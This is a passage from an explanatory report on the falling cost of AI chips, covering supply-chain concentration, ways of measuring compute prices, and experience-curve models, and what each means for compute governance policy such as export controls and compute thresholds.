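# Modelling the falling cost of AI chips, and what its uncertainty means for compute governance

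## AI chips, learning curves and compute governance: the background

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. Prominent examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Developers link thousands of them in data centres to get the computing power known as "compute". Compute governance is policy that acts on AI by managing access to compute or monitoring it. The United States already restricts which chips firms may sell to China, and several governments attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

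How well such policies work depends partly on the cost of computing power and how fast it falls. Economists usually explain falling costs through learning by doing, where producers get better at making something as they make more of it, and induced innovation, where profit or scarcity draws research towards it. Economic models of AI often assume one or the other. Both are hard to apply to chips because several steps of production have only one to three serious suppliers, so forecasting the cost partly means forecasting what a few firms will do.

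### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia designs and sells its Blackwell chips but does not manufacture them. Google, Amazon and AMD also leave the manufacturing of their chips to other firms. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025, and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. China's Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the supply chain, cites analysts who put a single firm's share of accelerators at 86%. Part of the gap may come from the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which Epoch AI counts and a tally of open-market sales would miss. Designers also rely on outside firms. Three companies hold 74% of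 the market for design software, and Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's partner on the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's partners on Trainium.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes Blackwell and nearly every other AI chip apart from Huawei's. Counterpoint Research put TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung at 6% and the Chinese foundry SMIC at 5%. For the second quarter, another research firm, TrendForce, put TSMC's share at 72.5% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), close to Counterpoint's 73%. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% of a wider market in 2026, one that includes companies making their own chips.

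For forecasting AI chips, TSMC's share of production at advanced process nodes is more useful than these figures, which all include older technology. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, which the industry labels in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer generation, though the label no longer corresponds to the size of any feature on the chip. The leading AI chips of 2025 were made on nodes of 3 to 5 nanometres, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's production at advanced nodes.

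Chips made on a new node are expensive at first. TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because the company was starting its 2-nanometre expansion, according to TSMC's explanation in Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Early costs are often high because yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, is low. A foundry makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work. Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer costs $18,000 and holds 60 chips. Each working chip then costs $600 at a 50% yield and $333 at a 90% yield. Yield also affects which foundry wins orders. Counterpoint Research considers better yield at 2 nanometres the key to Samsung's winning advanced business.

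TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company, for its most complex tool, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns onto the wafer. No other company makes these machines.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it in the same package and is the chip's most expensive component. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, SK hynix had 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so a leader can lose share quickly, though so far only to another of these three firms. No Chinese company appears in the HBM figures, but CXMT, a Chinese maker of DRAM (the ordinary memory that is stacked to make HBM), grew from 4% to 10% of the DRAM market over the same year.

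Packaging joins the memory to the processor. TSMC's process for this is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and Akimitsu, using a TrendForce figure for 2025, puts TSMC's share of this step at about 90%. Supply has been short since 2023, and customers have looked for capacity elsewhere. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* lists packaging firms such as SPIL and Amkor among the alternatives. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that Nvidia has booked over half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027. The process from fabricating the processor to shipment takes roughly sixteen weeks, and packaging comes about halfway through.

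A cost model depends on which of these steps limits output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers outside China used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. A foundry could in principle have shifted wafers from phones to AI chips, but there was almost no spare memory or packaging to go with them. This may already have changed, because by the third quarter of 2026 TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were full and AI-related demand for advanced nodes also exceeded supply.

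Our Blackwell chip most likely ends up with one of five American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone holds roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

Akimitsu puts many of these steps on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing scores 1,410, design software 2,030, HBM 4,174, CoWoS packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography about 10,000. (The HBM shares for mid-2026 would bring that score down to about 3,900, which is still the concentration of fewer than three equal firms.)

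A supplier with a high score may still be unable to raise the cost of chips by much. Akimitsu points out that a small rise in an input's price raises a product's unit cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1% to the total, but losing the gallium altogether would stop production. HBM carries the risks of both higher costs and halted production, because it is scarce and makes up a large part of a chip's cost. Inputs with either a small or a large share of the cost can be chokepoints, meaning steps with so few suppliers that restricting them restricts everyone downstream.

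### Why regulators look to computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people) because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because so few firms produce it.

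Large clusters of AI chips are easy to detect because of their physical size. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and it needs permits, a power supply and a building that is visible on satellite images. The biggest sites have since become far more conspicuous. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record holder of June 2025 had the capacity of 300,000 H100s. But a regulator cannot tell from the outside what runs inside a building, and Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could hide a data centre underground or within another industrial plant. Epoch AI also estimates that leading chips double their computation per watt about every 2.7 years, so any fixed amount of computing needs less and less electricity and gets easier to conceal, even as the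 largest sites grow.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, so access to it can't be restricted in this way. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Exclusion from chips is only partial, however, because they can be smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country.

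Counting chips is more straightforward because they are discrete objects with known specifications. Analysts convert different models to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* applies this method to company accounts, analyst estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. A regulator who could demand sales records should do considerably better than an outsider with no legal powers, though peak specifications would still be an imperfect guide to how much useful work the chips do.

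Concentration makes all of this easier, because a regulator has fewer firms to question or license. Sastry and colleagues warned that the structure of the supply chain could change, and the market shares they gave are now out of date. The foundry step has become more concentrated, which helps regulators. According to Counterpoint Research, TSMC's share was 65% in the second quarter of 2024, ten percentage points lower than in late 2026. Among the limits of the approach that Sastry and colleagues list, two depend on how costs fall. Hardware progress puts a given amount of computing within reach of more people, and controls give a restricted country an incentive to build its own supply chain.

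### Experience curves and induced innovation

An experience curve, also known as Wright's law, relates the cost of making one unit of a product to the number of units that producers have ever made:

c = a·X^(−b)

Here c is the unit cost, X is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Most people find b hard to picture, so they quote the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), which is the percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles.

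Suppose the learning rate is 20%, which makes b about 0.32, and a chip costs $100 to make once the industry has produced a million of them. The cost falls to $80 at two million chips and $64 at four million. The second doubling saves $16 per chip, compared with $20 for the first, and takes twice as many chips, because each doubling requires as much new output as all the production before it. If output is steady, each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the last, but if output grows exponentially, doublings happen at roughly regular intervals.

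Chipmakers can clearly improve yield through this kind of learning, because engineers who run more wafers see more defects and find more of the causes. That makes an experience curve plausible for chips, but it does not determine the learning rate.

Induced innovation is research prompted or redirected by prices, scarcity, market size or policy. For example, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) might lead a chip designer to develop a processor that needs less of it.

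Learning by doing lowers cost as a by-product of production, so it stops when production stops. Induced innovation requires deliberate spending on research, and it can cut the cost of a product not yet made in quantity. Under an export ban, the two mechanisms can have opposite effects. If the ban keeps a country's factories from getting machines, they make fewer chips, and on an experience curve their costs fall more slowly. But the shortage also raises the reward for inventing a way around it, and if research responds strongly enough, costs could fall faster than they would have without the ban. A model that includes only one of these mechanisms therefore assumes the direction of the ban's effect instead of estimating it from data.

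### What policymakers need a cost forecast for

One use is to judge how long a chokepoint will last. A chokepoint lasts until a rival can offer a substitute at a price buyers will accept, which is much harder for some of the steps described above than for others. EUV lithography took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, whereas established packaging firms are already adding capacity alongside TSMC. Restricting a supplier's sales can also end a chokepoint sooner, because the customers who are cut off have to buy from the rival.

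A government that imposes export controls will want to know how fast the restricted country's own chip costs are falling. Huawei's chips already come from a separate manufacturing chain. SMIC had another record quarter in the third quarter of 2026, which Counterpoint Research attributes to strong local demand and orders moving from abroad. How much cheaper these chips become depends on how many the country makes, what its engineers can learn from producers elsewhere, and how much research the shortage prompts.

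For rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing, a different problem is predicting when many actors will be able to afford that amount. Sastry and colleagues reported that computation per dollar doubled every two to two and a half years. The cost of a training run falls from $100 million to $1 million after a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings. That takes about 13 years at the faster pace and nearly 17 at the slower one, so half a year's uncertainty in the doubling time produces more than three years' uncertainty in the date.

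Learning curves also affect whether it is worth subsidising a second source, such as another advanced foundry, as insurance against losing the first. Suppose the second producer has made an eighth as many chips as the leader. It is three doublings of cumulative output behind, so at a 20% learning rate its unit cost is nearly twice the leader's, if neither learns anything from the other. A subsidy that covers the difference lets the second producer sell chips and gain experience. But if both firms' cumulative output grows at the same rate, the second producer's costs stay nearly double and it needs the subsidy indefinitely. To catch up, it has to grow faster than the leader for years. Samsung is the nearest thing to a second source for TSMC's customers, but its share of the foundry market fell from about 10% in mid-2024 to 6% in the third quarter of 2026.

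## Measuring what AI computing power costs

The unit cost c in an experience curve for AI chips could mean the cost of making a chip, the price a buyer pays for it, the rent for an hour's use, or the price of a given amount of computation. These have changed at different speeds, and in 2026 some moved in opposite directions, so a forecaster has to choose one before fitting a curve.

### What goes into the price of a chip

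Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The last two rows follow by subtraction, with the margin assuming a price of $35,000.

| Part of the price | Estimate |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (192 GB) | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Memory and logic lost in failed packages | about $1,000 |
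| Logic (two large pieces of processor silicon) | $900 |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | about $500 |
| Nvidia's margin | about $28,600 |

The $1,000 loss arises because nobody can recover the memory and logic from a package that fails its test. At a packaging yield of 80%, for example, parts that cost $3,800 per package cost $4,750 per working chip. Epoch AI allows for a yield of 65% to 95%, so the loss is one of the less certain numbers in the table.

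Nvidia has to pay for research, chip design and software out of its margin of roughly 80%, so much of that margin isn't profit. Its margin is probably lower on the servers and racks that bring in most of its Blackwell revenue. Across all products, its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The industry's totals also show a gap between cost and price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the 2025 component bill of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at about $53 billion, while Epoch AI's sales estimates for the same year, which include a few Chinese chips, total about $196 billion.

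Manufacturing cost is a better measure than price for studying learning by doing, because factories reduce it with practice. If Nvidia cut its margin on a $32,000 chip from 80% to 60%, the price would halve without any improvement in manufacturing. Conversely, a 20% fall in the B200's manufacturing cost would save about $1,300, less than 4% of the price. Better yield at the foundry would save even less, since the logic accounts for under 3% of what the buyer pays. But forecasting who can afford chips requires forecasting prices, and therefore margins too.

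Any such breakdown also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that, across the four designers' chips, memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13% to 14%. The B200 estimate assumes memory costs about $15 per gigabyte. The investment bank Bernstein expects next-generation memory to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. At that price, the B200's memory alone would cost over $10,000, more than the whole chip now costs to make.

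The cost per unit of computation has fallen even though the cost of making a single chip has been rising. Epoch AI, in *Methodology*, estimates that the H200, from the generation before Blackwell, costs $3,480 to make, a little over half as much as the B200. An experience curve with one chip as its unit would therefore show costs going up.

### Chips, racks and rents

A buyer also needs servers, networking and cooling. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running language models on cheap second-hand hardware, cites a $600,000 quote for a system with eight B200 chips. That is $75,000 per chip, about twice the price of the chip alone.

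The gap between a chip's price and the per-chip cost of a full rack can also widen over time. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that Nvidia will charge $55,000 for each new Rubin chip, but that a rack of 72 will cost about $7.8 million, or $108,000 per chip. A rack of the previous generation, the GB300, costs about $4 million, or $56,000 per chip. Analysts' estimates differ, and Bernstein puts the Rubin rack at $9.1 million. A trend based on chip prices would miss much of the increase in rack costs.

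Many AI developers rent chips instead of buying them. In principle, the hourly rent should be close to the purchase price minus the resale value, divided by the hours of use, plus the hourly cost of electricity. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) applies this to a $400,000 server with eight H100s, or $50,000 per chip, and assumes that the server keeps a tenth of its value after three years of continuous use. The other $45,000 per chip comes to $1.71 an hour. Running costs bring the total to $1.89, within 1% of the market rent the paper uses for comparison.

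Actual rents vary far more than this suggests. *Spotlight* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an H100 cost an average of $10.08 an hour on standard terms at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and $2.87 on "spot" terms, which let the provider take the chip back at short notice. *AquiLLM* (2026) gives $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist cloud firms. A price series that switches between contract types could therefore show a threefold change in cost even if the hardware stayed the same.

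Rents also depend on how scarce chips are. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and October 2026 rents rose by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that prices for the newest Blackwell chips fell by 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that large blocks of well-networked chips were still getting more expensive.

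Rental prices are the right measure for someone budgeting for a training run this winter, but they are a poor basis for a long-run trend. A model fitted to 2026 rental prices would show computing power getting more expensive as the industry makes more chips. Rental data are improving, as S&P Global Energy has begun daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, with separate figures for interruptible service.

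### Counting the computation

The usual measure, performance per dollar, is a chip's peak operations per second divided by its inflation-adjusted purchase price. The peak comes from the specification sheet, and real workloads fall short of it by varying amounts.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes) released since the mid-2000s. Peak 16-bit operations per dollar rose 41% a year, but memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory) per dollar rose only about 8% a year. Work limited by memory bandwidth will therefore get cheaper at a rate closer to 8% a year.

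Achieved performance can also grow faster than the specifications. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

The number format also matters. Chips can work with numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations per second. AI developers have learned to manage with shorter numbers, so the gain is real, but Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go below the 4 to 8 bits now in use. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend that includes this gain assumes that number formats will keep getting shorter.

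"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, is an extreme case, describing a thousandfold gain in performance per chip between 2016 and 2024, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that it compares 16-bit operations on the older chip with 4-bit operations on the newer one. It also counts a doubling that the newer chip achieves only when at least half the numbers are zeros in a set pattern. Together these account for a factor of about eight, and without them growth is nearer 84% a year.

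Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, show that the estimated fall in cost depends on the number format used to rate the chips. In the same dataset, the cost of a given speed fell by 30% a year when they rated every chip at 16 bits, and by 41% a year when they rated each chip at the shortest format it supports.

One remedy is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits, so that an 8-bit operation counts for half as much as a 16-bit one. US export rules also use this measure, called Total Processing Performance. The adjustment doesn't remove the problem entirely. Nvidia's B300 is about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than the usual twice as fast, so its score is about 55% higher at 4 bits than at 8.

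### Epoch AI's sales-weighted series

Most published trends use launch prices and give every chip model equal weight, whether it sold a thousand units or a million. In a 2026 series Epoch AI instead weights chips by how much buyers spent on them. For each quarter Q,

performance per dollar (Q) = Σ [TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q)] / Σ [priceᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q)]

where TPPᵢ is the Total Processing Performance of chip i and the sums run over all chips sold that quarter. The series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Prices are for the chip or module without the server, in constant 2025 dollars.

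Performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). But it grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 20% in the fourth, and to 79% by the fourth quarter of 2025.

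The 49% figure averages one change of chip generation with the quiet period before it. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling the twelve quarters, so the interval gives little indication of how often a change as large as Blackwell will occur.

The series also can't show whether a given chip gets cheaper as Nvidia makes more of it. Epoch AI lowers the H100's price over time, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but keeps every other chip at a single price. Nearly all the measured growth therefore comes from buyers switching to newer designs. An experience curve fitted to these data would mostly reflect progress in chip design rather than learning in the factory.

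Comparisons between companies need care too. The table gives each chip's performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025 in which it sold.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (made for export to China) | 0.32 | Sale price |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | Sale price |
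| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | Procurement cost |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | Procurement cost |

Google's chip seems to offer more than twice as much as Nvidia's best, but the prices aren't comparable. Google and Amazon designed these chips for their own data centres, so there was no sale price to record. Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, which is the production cost plus the partner's margin. Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's own, much larger margin. If Epoch AI entered a Blackwell chip at its manufacturing cost, its performance per dollar would be about five times higher, and the GB200 would overtake the TPU. (This would be unfair in the other direction, since the TPU's price includes a margin for Google's partner, Broadcom.)

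The mixture of prices can distort the trend as well as the ranking. If Google replaced some of its Nvidia chips with TPUs, the average would rise even if no chip had become cheaper to make. Google and Broadcom have recently started selling TPUs to outside customers, and those sales, at market prices, would lower the average.

### Why other trends differ

Some papers report how fast cost falls and others how fast performance per dollar rises, and the percentages are not interchangeable. If cost falls by 41% a year, a dollar buys 1/0.59 = 1.69 times as much computing power after a year, a rise of 69%. The table gives the main estimates in the same measure.

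| Source | What it measures | Rise in performance per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, long-run trend | Successive chip generations since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 43% | 1.9 years |
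| Zheng and colleagues | The same GPUs, each at its shortest format | 69% | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 series | 24 chips weighted by spending, adjusted for bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

The two 16-bit estimates nearly agree once they are converted to the same units. Most of the remaining spread comes from differences in number format and choice of chips.

Two earlier Epoch AI studies found growth of 30% a year at both 16 and 32 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why their 16-bit figure is higher. Epoch AI covered 170 devices, many of them rarely used for AI, and fitted separate trends for tensor cores, the circuits for multiplying matrices that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat tensor cores as the next step in a single trend. This seems right for AI, because buyers of AI chips use the tensor cores, but it means that part of the 41% comes from a one-off change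 in design.

At 32-bit precision, performance per dollar grew at about the same rate for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (31% a year) as for the wider group of GPUs (30%). The Nvidia GPUs' performance grew faster, by 51% a year against 28%, but their launch prices also rose by about 15% a year.

Inflation explains a little more of the difference, because Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for it. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's 49% becomes 45%. Missing prices are probably a bigger problem. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its top chips, so Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis.

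For a forecast of ten years or more, a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years is better supported than one of 1.7 years because it is based on several generations of chips. The sales-weighted series is better evidence of how much computing power buyers have recently been getting for their money.

### The cost of a given capability

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the cost of hardware, because software has improved too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured this on benchmarks (standard tests) of science, mathematics and programming. They multiplied the number of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, by the price per token on each date from April 2024 to November 2025, then estimated how the price of a given score changed over time.

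For models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price fell five- to tenfold a year. Hardware improved only about 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year on most of the measures above. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated an improvement of about threefold a year.

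These averages cover widely varying rates. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The estimates are also for the cost of running models and may not apply to training. And the cost of running the best available model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and generate more tokens per answer.

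Token prices can fall while hardware costs rise. In November 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May and that customers renewing rentals of older Nvidia chips were paying up to twice their original rate, according to Observer.

Confusing the cost of a fixed amount of computation with the cost of a fixed capability leads to large errors. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, a fixed amount of computation becomes a hundred times cheaper in about 14 years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a fixed capability becomes a hundred times cheaper in just over three years. Forecasts for a rule that counts operations need only the hardware trend, while forecasts of who will be able to afford a certain capability need both.

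### A checklist for any quoted trend

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026), a widely used chart, comes with unusually clear notes. It uses purchase prices in 2024 dollars, leaves out electricity and cooling, and measures peak performance at 32 bits. A reader can see at once that it doesn't cover running costs, and that it may understate performance on AI work, which mostly uses shorter formats. Many quoted trends come with much less, and these are the things to look for:

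- **Whose cost is it?** It may be the manufacturer's, the buyer's or the renter's. Check that every chip in the series has the same kind of price.
- **What does the price include?** A chip can account for only half the price of the rack around it.
- **Is the percentage a fall in cost or a rise in performance per dollar?** Convert before comparing.
- **Did the number format change during the period?** If so, find out how much of the trend remains at a fixed format.
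- **Is the performance peak or measured?** For work limited by memory, look for a trend in memory bandwidth per dollar.
- **How much does each chip count?** Weighting by sales shows what buyers got, and equal weighting shows what designers released.
- **Are the prices adjusted for inflation?** This made a difference of four percentage points a year in Epoch AI's series.
- **How many generations does it cover?** Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which works out at 60% a year, almost double the long-run rate.
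- **Is it the cost of computation or of a capability?** A claim that costs are falling tenfold a year is almost certainly about capability.

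## Choosing an equation for the fall in cost

After choosing which cost to measure, a forecaster next decides what to assume makes it fall. Cost might depend on time, on the industry's cumulative production, or on its annual production, and it might stop falling at some minimum. Each of these assumptions has a standard equation.

| Model | Equation | If yearly output halves and stays there |
|---|---|---|
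| Time trend (Moore's law form) | c = c₀·e^(−mt) | Cost keeps falling at the same rate |
| Experience curve (Wright's law) | c = a·X^(−b) | Cost keeps falling, but more slowly |
| Economies of scale | c = k·q^(−s) | Cost rises, then stays level |
| Experience curve with a floor | c = f + a·X^(−b) | Cost falls more slowly towards f |

Here t is time in years, X is cumulative output, q is this year's output and f is the floor. The constants c₀, a and k set the starting level, and m, b and s set how fast cost falls. When m is small, it roughly equals the fraction by which cost falls each year, so m = 0.05 means a fall of about 5% a year.

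The time trend is the easiest to use because it needs no forecast of output. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for instance, assumes that chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues mention a study of generative AI's effect on productivity that also uses a single rate for hardware progress, a 24% annual fall in the price of a given speed.

An experience curve needs a forecast of output as well as a learning rate. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey that puts most published learning rates between 5% and 40%, which corresponds to b between about 0.07 and 0.7. Minerals and fossil fuels are exceptions, with b close to zero.

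Economies of scale come from spreading fixed costs, such as a chip's design or a factory's machines, over more units. In a growing industry, scale and experience increase together, so their effects on cost are hard to tell apart until output drops. Suppose each doubling of yearly output cuts unit cost by 20%. Halving output then raises unit cost by 25%. On an experience curve, the same drop in output would not raise unit cost, because producers keep what they have learned.

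A floor makes sense for any product with raw materials in it. If a product costs $100, of which $40 is the floor, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the rest by 20%, the first doubling lowers the total by 12% and the tenth by only 3%. After ten doublings the product costs $46, compared with $11 without a floor. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) uses "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative production. A curve with a floor is an experience curve in that looser sense, but it doesn't follow Wright's law.

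The height of a cost floor is hard to estimate from early data because the curve hardly bends until cost gets near the floor. Adding a floor can even make a forecast worse. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) note in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that with short data sets, fitting more than one parameter often reduces accuracy on new data.

### Steady growth makes the equations look alike

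Suppose cumulative output grows at a steady exponential rate g, so that X = X₀·e^(gt). Putting this into the experience curve gives

c = a·(X₀·e^(gt))^(−b) = a·X₀^(−b)·e^(−bgt)

Everything before the last factor is constant, so this is a time trend with m = b·g. If the learning rate is 20% (b = 0.32) and output grows at a rate of 0.25 a year, cost falls at a rate of 0.08 a year. A time trend with m = 0.08 and no learning produces the same data. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues credit this result to Sahal, who published it in 1979.

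Economies of scale are just as hard to pick out, because when yearly output grows steadily, cumulative output settles into growing at the same rate. With all three effects at work, cost falls at the rate

m + (b + s)·g

and the past trend reveals only the total.

Cumulative output grows more steadily than output itself, because adding up past production smooths out most of the fluctuations. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, give an example from US Army Air Forces procurement between January 1942 and January 1944. The monthly growth rate of output had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, while for cumulative output it was only about 0.6.

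So it isn't surprising that the time trend and the experience curve forecast about equally well when Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested both on 51 products and technologies. At each point in the historical data, they made forecasts using only the few years before it and compared the results with what happened next. To test the experience curve fairly, they supplied the actual growth in output, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

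They concluded that a time trend is more convenient and just as good if growth continues as before. An experience curve is more useful for judging a policy that would change output, provided that experience causes costs to fall.

### If sales of computing power slow down

For AI chips, the choice of equation can matter a great deal. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series has performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), also of Epoch AI, estimate that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative output has grown at that pace too, Sahal's result gives

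b = ln(1.49) / ln(2.5) = 0.399 / 0.916 ≈ 0.44

where ln, the natural logarithm, turns a yearly growth factor into an exponential rate. The learning rate is then 1 − 2^(−0.44), or 26%.

If output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, both equations predict that performance per dollar will improve 7.3-fold in five years (1.49⁵). If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, the time trend still gives 7.3-fold, but the experience curve gives 1.5^(0.44 × 5), or about 2.4-fold. With this slower growth, a hundredfold improvement would take about 12 years on the time trend and 26 on the experience curve.

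The 2.4-fold figure assumes that cumulative output immediately slows to 1.5-fold growth. If yearly sales slow to 1.5-fold growth instead, cumulative output keeps growing faster than that for a few years, because each year's sales are large compared with everything sold before. The improvement is then about threefold.

Some slowdown seems likely. Computing power sold equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar, so the two growth rates above imply that spending grows about 1.68-fold a year. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, and five more years of growth at that rate would take it past $13 trillion a year.

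The timing of recent progress is also some evidence against the experience curve. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023. With b = 0.44, growth on that scale sustained for a year would more than double performance per dollar, but performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024. Most of the gain came later, when sales were growing more slowly, whereas a simple experience curve implies faster gains when sales grow faster. Still, the series covers only one big change of chip generation, and new designs take years to reach buyers, so rejecting the curve on this basis would be rash.

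### Nordhaus's criticism

The calculation of b above assumes that all progress comes from production. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned against using learning curves in this way, because progress from other sources is counted as learning, which makes the estimated learning rates too high.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer set out the underlying model. Cost falls partly through experience and partly through outside progress at rate m, which would happen whatever the industry produced:

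c = a·X^(−b)·e^(−mt)

Price equals cost. Demand grows at rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and it also responds to price with an elasticity of ε, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by about ε%. When everything grows steadily, the solution is

rate of fall in cost = (m + b·d) / (1 − b·ε)

growth rate of output = (d + ε·m) / (1 − b·ε)

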